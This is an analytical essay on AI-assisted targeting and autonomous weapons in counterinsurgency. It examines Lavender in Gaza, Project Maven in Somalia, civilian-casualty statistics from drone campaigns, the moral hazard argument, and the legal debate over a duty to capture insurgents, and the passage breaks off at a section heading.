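The best-known real system of this kind is Lavender, an AI-assisted targeting system, not an autonomous weapon, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases.

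In an interview, *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak explained that the system gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It starts from a small number of confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else's data resemble theirs. The data include phone locations, payments, contacts and family ties. Users then choose a threshold, and people who score above it become potential targets. The method, called positive-unlabelled learning, needs examples of confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians. *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) says the training data also included some civil defence workers. Including them would tend to raise the scores of other people with similar habits and contacts.

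#### What an error rate of 10% would mean

The 10% most plausibly refers to the share of people on the list who were wrongly flagged. If Lavender had wrongly flagged a tenth of Gaza's roughly one million adult civilians, the list would have had at least 100,000 names, not 37,000. A tenth of the list is 3,700 people, so the system would have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.4% of adult civilians, a lower rate than in the example above.

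Only a tenth of the names were wrong partly because Gaza had so many fighters. The army puts Hamas's strength at tens of thousands, perhaps 3% of adults. In a district of 10,000 adults where 1% are insurgents, a system that found 90% of the insurgents and wrongly flagged civilians at Lavender's rate would flag 90 insurgents and about 37 civilians, so 29% of its targets would be civilians. The share of wrong names in one war therefore can't be assumed to hold in the next.

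The error rate also depends on who counts as a lawful target. The Israeli army includes any member of an organised armed group, while Melzer's guidance for the ICRC includes only members whose continuous function is to fight. If the system flagged an accountant in Hamas's military wing, the army would count that as correct, but Melzer's guidance would class the accountant as a civilian. By his standard, the error rate may well be above 10%.

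#### The army's reply

The IDF, Israel's army, told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". A longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), adds that being in the database can never be the sole basis for attacking someone. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike separately. The army maintains that such tools reduce errors, but neither statement gives an error rate.

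These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Six officers' accounts of their own unflattering conduct are better evidence of how carefully people checked those targets than a description of the rules. But the officers are anonymous, and Meyer points out that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The 10% figure, the most specific public one for a system of this kind, relies on those accounts.

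#### The threshold and the families

A government that wants more targets has a reason to lower the threshold. In a fiercely critical essay, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war. According to that account, the chief of staff said the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that it did not have that many approved targets. In the example of the 10,000 adults, suppose a lower threshold finds 95 insurgents instead of 90 but raises the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%. The force then finds 5 more insurgents and wrongly flags 396 more civilians.

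Misidentification was probably not the main cause of civilian deaths in the strikes Abraham describes. The officers said the army usually bombed marked men in their homes, often at night with their families present, and Meyer reports that it accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The army denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the officers are right, a perfect list would have spared the 3,700 and their families, but not the families of the other 33,300.

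Almost all the errors in the list would remain with autonomous weapons, because a brief check that a target is male removes very few of them. But autonomous weapons could avoid killing the target's relatives. A small drone that attacked one man in the street would kill fewer bystanders than a bomb on his house, if it found the right man and its operators waited until he was outside.

### The drones in Zaporizhzhia

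The attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 involved a weapon that apparently selected its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a group of about six Russian Molniya drones with cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Each had a small Nvidia computer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars. An operator would program the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where the software would pick the final target.

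In this case the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. One drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). The explosion killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Moffett, they were running for shelter.

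The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious interest in the story, but reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack. The published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

If the account is right, the drone killed three people because it could not fly round a building, not because it mistook anyone for a soldier. Its software may have recognised propane tanks correctly. A recognition test would not have revealed the danger, and without a radio link nobody could have called off the attack after seeing people nearby. The target profile was also a poor guide to which targets are lawful, since most propane tanks at petrol stations serve civilians. Moffett argues that treating all fuel containers as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The case therefore provides little evidence about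 whether a machine can recognise an insurgent, but it shows that civilian deaths per attack depend on more than recognition.

### Machines and soldiers under the same conditions

As Arkin argues, a machine can improve on soldiers without being perfect. About 80% of the people killed in checkpoint and convoy shootings in Iraq were civilians. The soldiers also faced a base-rate problem, since very few of the cars approaching them carried a bomb. The hypothetical system, with its 52%, would have done better.

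This is only a rough comparison, because the dead at checkpoints included passengers and the soldiers often had only seconds to decide. CNA's figure for misidentification in Afghanistan can't be used as an error rate either, because we would also need to know how many harmless farmers soldiers looked at and left alone.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares a small autonomous drone with a bomb in a hypothetical attack on an enemy headquarters in a city, with between five and ten civilians inside. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. The drone would recognise soldiers by their uniforms, but it would also shoot between three and five civilians because it would mistake some mops and brooms for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols. The article concludes that the law would forbid the bomb if the drone could do the job. That seems right for a headquarters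 full of uniformed soldiers. In a district of 10,000 people without uniforms, however, the drone would lose its most reliable cue and have to judge people by the objects they carry, some of which it would mistake for weapons. The alternative there may also be a patrol or an arrest, which would kill far fewer people than a bomb.

Insurgents can disguise themselves, which mainly lowers the share of them that a machine finds. If fighters wrap their rifles in sacking and that share falls from 90% to 45%, the system flags 45 insurgents and the same 99 civilians as before, so civilians rise from 52% to 69% of those flagged. An unfamiliar place mainly raises the number of wrong flags. If the machine's training data didn't include the long-handled tools used in a particular valley, and it wrongly flags 3% of civilians while still finding 90% of insurgents, the civilian share is 77%. Poor light can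 have both effects, which would bring the civilian share to 87%. Soldiers also have difficulty in poor light and unfamiliar places, and thermal cameras can help both soldiers and machines.

A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same footage and the same time to decide. The footage would include disguises, scenes at dusk and places absent from the training data, with realistically few insurgents among the civilians. The test would count both civilians mistaken for insurgents and insurgents mistaken for civilians. Armies seldom publish tests of weapons meant to attack people, so public debate relies largely on incidents and invented examples. The evidence doesn't support claims that machines already outperform soldiers at this task or that they never will.

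### When waiting and more sensors help

The optimists' best reply to the base-rate problem is that a machine can keep watching and can combine a camera with a heat sensor, a microphone and intercepted phone signals. Suppose the system in the example looks again at the 189 people it flagged and keeps only those it flags a second time. If the errors in the two looks are independent, 81 insurgents and about 1 civilian remain. The civilian share falls from 52% to roughly 1%, but the second look also removes 9 insurgents.

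Independence is a strong assumption, because a shepherd's stick that looks like a rifle at noon will probably still look like one at two o'clock, and a second sensor may be no better at telling them apart. If half of the wrongly flagged civilians have some lasting feature that causes the same error every time, about 50 of them remain after the second look, and the civilian share is 38%. The extra evidence has to be of a different kind, such as seeing the man use the stick to drive his sheep.

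Repeated scans protect civilians only if the force also requires the results to agree before it attacks. If a drone scans every adult in the district once a day and attacks on any single match, each extra day adds victims. With independent errors and a 1% false-match rate per scan, it would wrongly flag 26% of the civilians at least once within 30 days, or some 2,600 people.

Commanders may not use the time that software saves to check targets more carefully. *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, found that AI-assisted systems produce targets faster than people can validate them. By the officers' account, the army in Gaza had software that could have freed analysts to spend longer on each name, but they spent 20 seconds on each.

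*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes a stricter version of waiting. When nobody wears a uniform, a force should treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians and hold its fire until they commit a hostile act, and it should program its machines to do the same. This largely solves the base-rate problem, because few civilians point rifles at soldiers or at other civilians. The rule works best for a machine that guards a village or a road, because such a machine can wait for the other side to act first.

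But waiting for a visible attack defeats most of the purpose of killing insurgents on sight. A machine that follows this rule will not shoot a known commander on his way to market, and it will miss the lookout and the man with the phone. A force that wants to stop those people too has to find out who they are, which usually means sending someone to ask them.

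## Will force be used more often when no soldier is at risk?

A machine that can wait without putting soldiers at risk may kill fewer civilians per attack, but the death toll also depends on how many attacks the force carries out. Critics of uncrewed weapons expect more attacks, because a government has less reason to hold back when none of its own people are at risk.

### The moral hazard argument

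The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. A driver insured against theft may stop locking the car, because the insurer would bear the loss. In war, moral hazard is the tendency to use force more readily when someone else suffers the consequences. Human Rights Watch raised this worry about autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity*. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps have raised it about drones.

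1. A government expects some of its soldiers to die if it fights, and it holds back partly because voters dislike such losses (an assumption that researchers have tested in survey experiments).
2. Uncrewed weapons remove most of these losses.
3. People who live near the targets still die, but their deaths weigh less in the decision, especially if they live in another country and have no vote.
4. The government therefore attacks more often, and the total number of civilians killed can rise even if each attack kills fewer.

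In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) see this pattern in the American drone campaign outside declared war zones, mainly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. President Obama authorised a strike there every 5.4 days on average, ten times the Bush administration's rate. He admitted that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy".

The tenfold rise is weaker evidence of moral hazard than it looks. Bush's drones had no crews on board either, so the risk to Americans was much the same under both presidents. Moral hazard may explain why the growth met so little resistance, but other things must also have changed, presumably the number of drones, the intelligence that guided them and the list of groups the United States wanted to fight.

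Ann Rogers, who has co-written a book on drone warfare, takes the argument further in an essay on Gaza (abstract in the Geographical Imaginations blog post *Playing a blinder*). She argues that drones can watch a place for a long time, so their crews see more possible targets, and that commanders use drones more freely because they are accurate as well as safe for their crews. On this view, precision itself can raise the number of attacks. For example, an officer who would never bomb a crowded house might well approve sending a small drone in through the window.

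But removing soldiers also removes some reasons to attack. No one would need to call in aircraft to rescue a patrol of machines, and a wrecked robot would leave no angry comrades like the Marines at Haditha. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes a similar point about states. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Space Daily quotes him as saying that the summit would very likely have continued if the plane had been a drone. He doesn't claim that drones prevent war.

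### Body armour and the price of a machine

Kyle Bogosian, a former artilleryman who has defended autonomous weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the moral hazard argument would also apply to body armour and medics. They keep soldiers alive too, and nobody wants to ban them to make politicians more careful. He adds that remotely controlled weapons protect a government from losses just as much as autonomous ones do, so banning only autonomous weapons would leave the problem in place. Machines also cost money, and a government that valued each machine as highly as the soldier it replaced would be no keener on war than before.

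The comparison with body armour shows that moral hazard is not a sufficient reason to reject a technology that protects soldiers, but it doesn't show that the effect is small. A soldier in body armour is still in danger, and his government still has to send him and may have to explain his death. A government that sends only machines can bring its expected casualties close to zero, so its behaviour could change far more. People can worry about moral hazard without wanting soldiers to die as a check on politicians, because a state can protect its soldiers and restrain itself in other ways, such as by requiring a senior official to approve each strike.

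Bogosian's argument about cost is stronger for expensive machines. Losing a Reaper hurts a defence budget, but losing a cheap quadcopter hardly matters, and no government values a quadcopter as highly as a soldier. He accepts that governments may go to great lengths to avoid losing people, and that using machines could therefore reduce their overall losses in war.

His main reply is that wars would have to become much more frequent to cancel out the lives saved. If half of the people who die in wars are combatants and machines replace all combatants, wars would have to more than double in frequency before total deaths rose. In a simple model of how governments decide whether to fight, he found that robots would raise total casualties only if the saving from losing machines instead of soldiers exceeded a third of the total costs of war. He thought either outcome was possible.

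### How much extra fighting cancels the gain

By Bogosian's own figures, the Iraq War killed 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians, or 139,800 people. If machines had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, 135,000 people would still have died, a reduction of 3.4%. About 3.6% more fighting, or less than four extra months in a war of almost nine years, would have brought the total back to 139,800.

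As before, if deaths per use of force fall to a fraction *r* of their old level, total deaths stay the same when force is used 1/*r* times as often. The table applies this to several assumptions.

| What the machines change | Deaths avoided at the same level of fighting | Extra fighting that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| They replace coalition troops in Iraq | 3.4% of all deaths | 3.6% |
| They replace combatants on both sides in Iraq | 28% of all deaths | 40% |
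| They replace combatants on both sides, and half of the dead would have been combatants | 50% of all deaths | 100% |
| They lower civilian deaths per attack by 30% | 30% of the force's civilian victims | 43% |

Bogosian's large margin therefore requires both sides to fight with machines. Insurgents do fly drones, but the purpose of counterinsurgency is to find the insurgents themselves. Even if the Iraqi fighters had stayed at home and sent robots, the margin would have been 40% rather than 100%, because 72% of the dead were civilians. Bogosian expects robots to have a worse effect in foreign interventions and peacekeeping than in wars of national security.

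Replacing soldiers does not directly save any civilians. If only civilian deaths count, the result depends on the last row of the table. Insurgents and militias killed many of the 100,000 civilians who died in Iraq. Better American weapons would have saved those people only if they had also weakened the insurgents and militias.

A counterinsurgency has usually begun already, and its commanders decide from week to week how many attacks to carry out. That number changes much more easily than the number of wars, as the American drone campaigns show. Governments start wars rarely and for many reasons, so it is hard to imagine wars becoming twice as frequent.

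More fighting isn't necessarily bad. Bogosian thinks that foreign efforts to stabilise a country do good at least half the time, and he points out that the American withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 contributed to the rise of Islamic State. A government that could stay without losing soldiers might protect people it would otherwise abandon. This is a reason to accept moral hazard in some wars, but only if the attacks weaken the insurgents.

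### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

The best-known evidence suggests that drones harm more civilians per attack than crewed aircraft, in which case their precision would not offset any rise in attacks. A study by Larry Lewis, covering mid-2010 to mid-2011, found that drones in Afghanistan harmed civilians at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* also cites this finding. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013), the military has published only the study's executive summary.

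Readers have often misunderstood the finding because it uses two similar words. An "engagement" is any use of force against a target, and an "incident" is an engagement that causes civilian casualties, as Lewis explained to Geographical Imaginations. The two are related as follows:

casualties per engagement = share of engagements that harm civilians × casualties per incident

Lewis found that a drone attack was ten times as likely to harm civilians as an attack by a crewed aircraft, and that the number of casualties per incident was about the same. He stressed that drones had not necessarily caused more casualties overall. The total also depends on the number of attacks. If crewed aircraft carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 1% harm civilians, and drones carry out 100, of which 10% do, then at four casualties per incident each causes 40 casualties. Lewis also would not assume that the tenfold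 ratio holds elsewhere.

The ratio may also partly reflect differences in the missions given to drones and jets. If commanders sent drones after individuals who lived among civilians and sent jets to bomb fighters on open hillsides, drones would have a worse record even with equally careful crews. Outsiders can't check this without the classified data. The main lesson of the CNA study is that training, planning, intelligence and learning from mistakes protect civilians more than the choice of aircraft does. That lesson should also apply to autonomous weapons, because people would still choose which target profiles the software uses and where it searches.

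### Thirty times worse, or a third better

In 2016, Zenko and Wolf reported an even larger ratio in *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?* They concluded that drone strikes were roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as strikes by crewed aircraft. They compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with mostly crewed air campaigns in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. They thought the difference was probably due to missiles accurately hitting the wrong people.

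The comparison has serious faults, most of which Barela and Plaw (2016) identified in *The Precision of Drones*. Zenko and Wolf counted civilian deaths per bomb or missile in Iraq and Syria but per strike in the drone campaigns, and one strike can use several missiles. The coalition in Iraq and Syria dropped 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 strikes, about 3.4 per strike. Zenko and Wolf also averaged the 1,118 deaths recorded by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, with the 35 that the Pentagon admitted, which almost halved the crewed campaign's toll. They made no such adjustment for drones. They also compared two years of bombing in Iraq and Syria with about seven years of drone strikes, most of them from a time when drones killed many more civilians.

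Barela and Plaw found that from 2014 to 2016, the mostly crewed campaigns killed 0.099 civilians per strike and the drone campaigns killed 0.067, about a third fewer. But the drone rate comes from only 130 strikes and about nine deaths, so five more deaths, which a single strike could cause, would have reversed the result.

Barela and Plaw's figures for Afghanistan are just as fragile. In 2015, drones carried out about two thirds of American strikes there and caused less than a third of the civilian deaths. However, a single attack by a crewed gunship on a hospital in Kunduz killed 42 people that year, and it largely determines the result of the comparison. Barela and Plaw conclude that the data do not support a firm conclusion either way. They also note that the wars differ, because fighters in Pakistan hid among civilians while Islamic State held territory and fought along fronts.

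### Near certainty in Pakistan

The record in Pakistan is better evidence about the effects of rules than about the effects of aircraft. Under Bush, officials could approve a drone strike with "reasonable certainty", a standard that allowed for some civilian deaths. In May 2013, Obama announced a stricter policy for places outside declared war zones. Officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the right target and that no civilian would die. The target also had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, and capturing him had to be infeasible.

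Raman and colleagues estimated how many lives this "near certainty" standard saved in Pakistan. They used regression discontinuity, which fits one trend to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it, and treats a sudden gap between the two as the effect of the policy. Officials who had worked on the strikes told the researchers that the practice had changed long before the speech, so they placed the cutoff 18 to 30 months earlier, between late 2010 and late 2011. Civilian deaths dropped at that point by an estimated 12 a month, or two per strike. The researchers calculated that the standard prevented about 320 deaths.

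Civilian deaths fell before Obama announced the policy, not after it. Barela and Plaw compiled yearly figures that show how the campaign changed in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where drones carried out about 95% of strikes. The figures are averages of three databases and use minimum estimates of civilian deaths.

| Year | Strikes | Civilian deaths (minimum) | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
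| 2009 | 55 | 94 | 1.70 |
| 2010 | 117 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 2011 | 86 | 57 | 0.66 |
| 2012 | 103 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 2013 | 56 | 23 | 0.40 |
| 2014 | 48 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 2015 | 45 | 2 | 0.05 |

A reduction of 12 deaths a month looks too large compared with these figures. In 2011, the databases recorded fewer than five deaths a month across three countries combined. These minimum estimates are probably too low, but they would have to be far too low for a reduction of 12 to be possible. A regression discontinuity also depends heavily on the months around the cutoff, so one or two very deadly strikes shortly before it could have inflated the estimate.

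Some of the improvement also came before the 2013 rules. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* reports that civilians were killed in 64 to 70% of strikes before 2008, about a third in 2008 and 2009, and 13 to 14% from 2010 on. The 2013 rules also never applied to parts of Pakistan. According to Reprieve, a legal charity, Obama had signed a secret order that let signature strikes continue there. Tighter oversight probably saved lives, but the evidence does not show how many, and the published standard was only one part of that oversight.

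Even the basic counts are uncertain, because the databases rely on news reports that sometimes disagree about where a strike took place. Good Authority's *Ethical and methodological issues in assessing drones' civilian impacts in Pakistan* notes that nobody can independently verify which report is right.

If the figures are roughly correct, they count against a simple version of the moral hazard argument. Between 2009 and 2010, strikes more than doubled but civilian deaths fell by half, because deaths per strike fell by almost 80%. As many as 41 of the civilians killed in 2009 died when a ship, not a drone, fired cruise missiles at a target in Yemen. Without them, the toll would still have fallen, from 53 to 42. After 2010 the number of strikes also declined, to 45 in 2015, although flying a drone had become no more dangerous for Americans. A government can restrain itself without the threat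 of losing soldiers, but that restraint depends on officials choosing to maintain it, and later officials can drop it.

### Project Maven in Somalia

American aircraft have attacked the Islamist insurgents of al-Shabaab in Somalia since 2007. The Pentagon brought its AI-assisted targeting programme, Project Maven, to Baledogle, an airbase there where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

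Namir Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. He published the results with The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) and with Airwars as *Maven's dawn* (2026). The counts below are Airwars data reported in the Intercept article and taken here from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from these counts.

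| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. As in Lewis's study of Afghanistan, a larger share of strikes harmed civilians, but the strikes that did so were not much deadlier than before.

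Comparing whole presidencies gives a partly different result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites Airwars figures of 67 strikes and ground operations under Bush and Obama, with at least 59 alleged civilian deaths, and 276 in Trump's first term, with at least 134. By these figures, deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49 while total deaths more than doubled. The two comparisons differ on whether attacks became more precise, but in both, the increase in attacks raised the death toll.

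All these counts include strikes that the United States has not confirmed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counts only declared or likely American actions, and estimates that they have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The lower figure is below the 104 deaths in the four years Shabibi covers, so his comparison probably includes more doubtful cases. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reports that the American military had acknowledged far fewer, only five civilian deaths in 282 attacks. The article also describes how Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter died on 1 April 2018.

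#### New software or looser rules

Maven may have caused some of the increase, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But earlier in 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The new rules required less and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The rule change alone could explain both more strikes and more harm per strike.

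Bot Mutiny reports that Shabibi's article acknowledges these other causes. Monthly figures might partly separate them. If strikes rose as soon as the rules changed, the software can't have caused that first increase. A second increase after December would suggest that Maven contributed, though the new rules may also have taken months to have their full effect.

A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but the military may be unable to tell which strikes used it. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An official had said that Maven helped find the targets of more than 85 strikes that night. According to Airwars in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked about al-Rawi, a spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether Maven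 had helped find the target of that strike.

In at least one reported case, such software may have led to an attack that would otherwise not have happened. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most surveillance was focused on his compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two farm labourers and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they had been on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. American soldiers were about 300 metres away, so the commander may have been protecting them, but without the software he might not have known about the vehicle.

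Removing soldiers from danger can't explain the increase in Somalia, because the Americans were already using drones before 2017. Moral hazard may still have affected how they introduced the software, since people testing a new weapon may well take more chances where errors do little harm to their own side. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. She writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, although they were not lower for the Somalis near the targets.

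#### The strikes of 2026

The bombing has since reached record levels. By 3 December 2026, US Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). When The Nation published its article, it had counted only 31 declared strikes under President Biden. The official number is probably incomplete, because a Guardian investigation found a covert drone campaign with the United Arab Emirates in Puntland, in north-east Somalia, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

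Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so nobody can calculate civilian deaths per strike from the official record. At the rates Shabibi found for the years around 2017, 106 strikes would have killed roughly 40 to 55 civilians, but the current rate may be quite different. One set of strikes, at Jamaame in November 2025, killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to a Guardian investigation cited in DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026).

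The new numbers also don't show that safety for Americans leads to more attacks. *US Launches Series of Airstrikes in Somalia Amid Heavy Fighting* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that many of the November strikes accompanied heavy ground fighting, including a major offensive by Danab, a Somali special forces unit that the United States trained and armed. Some of the strikes may have protected Somali soldiers, who were at great risk. Wanting to protect allies on the ground can lead to more strikes even when the aircraft carry no crew.

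### From remote control to autonomy

Remotely operated drones have already removed the danger to their crews, so making them autonomous would save few additional soldiers. It would mainly save labour. Each remotely operated drone needs a crew, so the number of trained people limits the number of attacks. Software has already reduced the number of people needed to choose targets. Airwars reports that, according to a former intelligence official, a 20-person team using Maven and related software outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If drones also attacked without operators, a small staff could in principle run a very large number of attacks.

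Evidence from drones therefore probably understates how many more attacks autonomous weapons would make possible. It is a weaker guide to how many more governments would carry out, because a government can set limits unrelated to staffing, such as capping the number of weapons launched each week or requiring a named official to approve every area in which they search. The drone strikes in Pakistan declined while the technology improved, which suggests that such limits can work for a time.

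Autonomous weapons may also do jobs that soldiers on foot do now. Replacing those soldiers would reduce the risk to troops much more than replacing a crewed jet with a Reaper does, so drones are a poor guide to these cases. A government that won't send a company of infantry into a hostile valley may be willing to send 50 machines.

### What would have happened without the strike

Casualty records do not show what the government would have done without drones. A drone strike may replace a bombing by a crewed aircraft, a raid by soldiers, or nothing at all. David Sanger, quoted by Good Authority, judged that civilian casualties in Pakistan were far lower than conventional bombs would have caused. He may well be right, but that comparison is appropriate only for strikes that replaced a bombing.

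Suppose a drone strike kills 0.35 civilians on average, 30% fewer than the 0.5 killed by a bombing. A hundred drone strikes then kill 35 civilians. If each strike replaced a bombing, the drones saved 15 lives. If only 50 strikes replaced bombings and the other 50 replaced nothing, the drones killed 10 more civilians than the 25 the bombings would have killed. The drones save civilian lives only if more than 70 of the 100 strikes replaced a bombing. This is equivalent to the 43% limit in the earlier table, because 100 strikes is about 43% more than 70.

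The real share is unknown and probably differed from place to place. In Afghanistan, where the Americans had thousands of troops and many aircraft, drones often did jobs that other forces could have done. In Pakistan's tribal areas, the United States had few people on the ground. Chris Woods, quoted in Geographical Imaginations, observes that the CIA was escalating its secret air war in Pakistan just as McChrystal was cutting back air strikes in Afghanistan. Raman and colleagues write that officials regarded drones as the "least bad option" against militants sheltering in weak states. Without drones, some of those officials might have sent soldiers or jets, but many would surely have left the militants alone or pressed the Pakistani government to deal with them.

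An army could narrow this gap by recording, for every strike it approves, what it would have done without the autonomous weapon. Officers would sometimes guess wrong or give answers that made them look good, but even rough answers would show whether the weapons were replacing bombs or adding to them. The comparison also changes if the alternative was a raid to arrest the suspect. Soldiers and the suspect's neighbours might have died in the raid, but it could also have ended without a shot, and a man arrested by mistake could have explained the error.

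## Must an insurgent be captured when he could be?

If soldiers try to arrest a man they have mistaken for an insurgent, he has a chance to tell them so, but the law of war may not require them to try. Lawyers agree that soldiers must not kill prisoners or people who have surrendered. They disagree about whether soldiers may kill a correctly identified insurgent who has not surrendered but whom they could arrest. Some hold that they may, simply because he is a fighter. Others hold that they may not when killing is plainly unnecessary, but most of them make an exception when an arrest would endanger the soldiers. That exception matters much less if machines make the arrests instead of soldiers.

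### The case for killing on sight

In war, a soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to an army, so the enemy may shoot him while he sleeps or eats, without warning him or offering to accept his surrender. Defenders of kill-on-sight apply the same rule to the fighting members of an insurgent group. Two of the best known are W. Hays Parks, a retired Marine colonel who advised the Pentagon on the law of war, and Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer. In *Wound, capture, or kill*, Schmitt (2013) concludes that existing law does not require soldiers to capture or wound an enemy fighter instead of killing him, even when they could.

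Opponents' main practical objection to a duty to capture is that soldiers need a rule they can apply in a second. Under a kill-on-sight rule, a soldier has to ask whether the man is a fighter and whether he has surrendered or is out of the fight. A duty to capture would add harder questions, such as whether the man would resist and whether his friends are in the next house. A court might later have months to review the soldier's answers. Parks thought the duty was borrowed from police work, where officers are expected to try milder force first.

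Another reason is fairness between the two sides. Insurgents may try to kill a government soldier at any hour, and a rule that protected them whenever they put down their rifles would give them an advantage. In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC gives this as a reason for leaving a group's regular fighters open to attack between operations. These fighters can also protect themselves by surrendering.

The argument from clarity is strong for a patrol under fire. It is much weaker when officers have watched a man for days and are choosing between a missile and a raid, because they have time to consider whether they could arrest him. Autonomous weapons would often be in the second situation. Their programmers have months to write a more complicated rule, though the weapon would still have to apply it correctly.

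### Necessity and the insurgent who visits his relatives

Section IX of the ICRC's guidance is the most influential statement of the opposing view. It allows soldiers to use only as much force against a lawful target as a legitimate military aim actually requires at the time. Melzer derives this limit from two general principles of the law of war: military necessity, which permits the force required to make the enemy submit, and humanity, which forbids death and suffering that serve no military purpose.

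He does not derive a general duty to capture from the two principles. In a large battle, he expects them to add almost nothing to the specific rules of war. They matter more as a force gains control over the place where it operates, and they may become decisive when it pursues selected individuals in conditions close to peacetime policing. Much of counterinsurgency fits that description, at least in towns the government holds.

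Melzer gives the example of an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-controlled territory. The visit does not restore the commander's protection from attack, but the police or army may be able to arrest him without killing him. Another example is an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, it may be able to arrest him at no extra risk to its forces or to the people around him. Melzer concludes that soldiers can hardly be required to run additional risks to take an armed enemy alive, but that killing him where there is manifestly no need would "defy basic notions of humanity".

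The experts the ICRC consulted never agreed on this section. Some thought that a force may kill only when it cannot capture, and others insisted that the law contains no such rule. The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests, because according to the ICRC's notes on the meetings, nobody claimed that soldiers must accept more risk to save an enemy fighter or that they may kill him where there is manifestly no military need. Parks, whose 2010 article is subtitled "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect", complained that the ICRC had asked the experts to define direct participation in hostilities, not to decide how much force soldiers may use.

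#### The Israeli judgment of 2006

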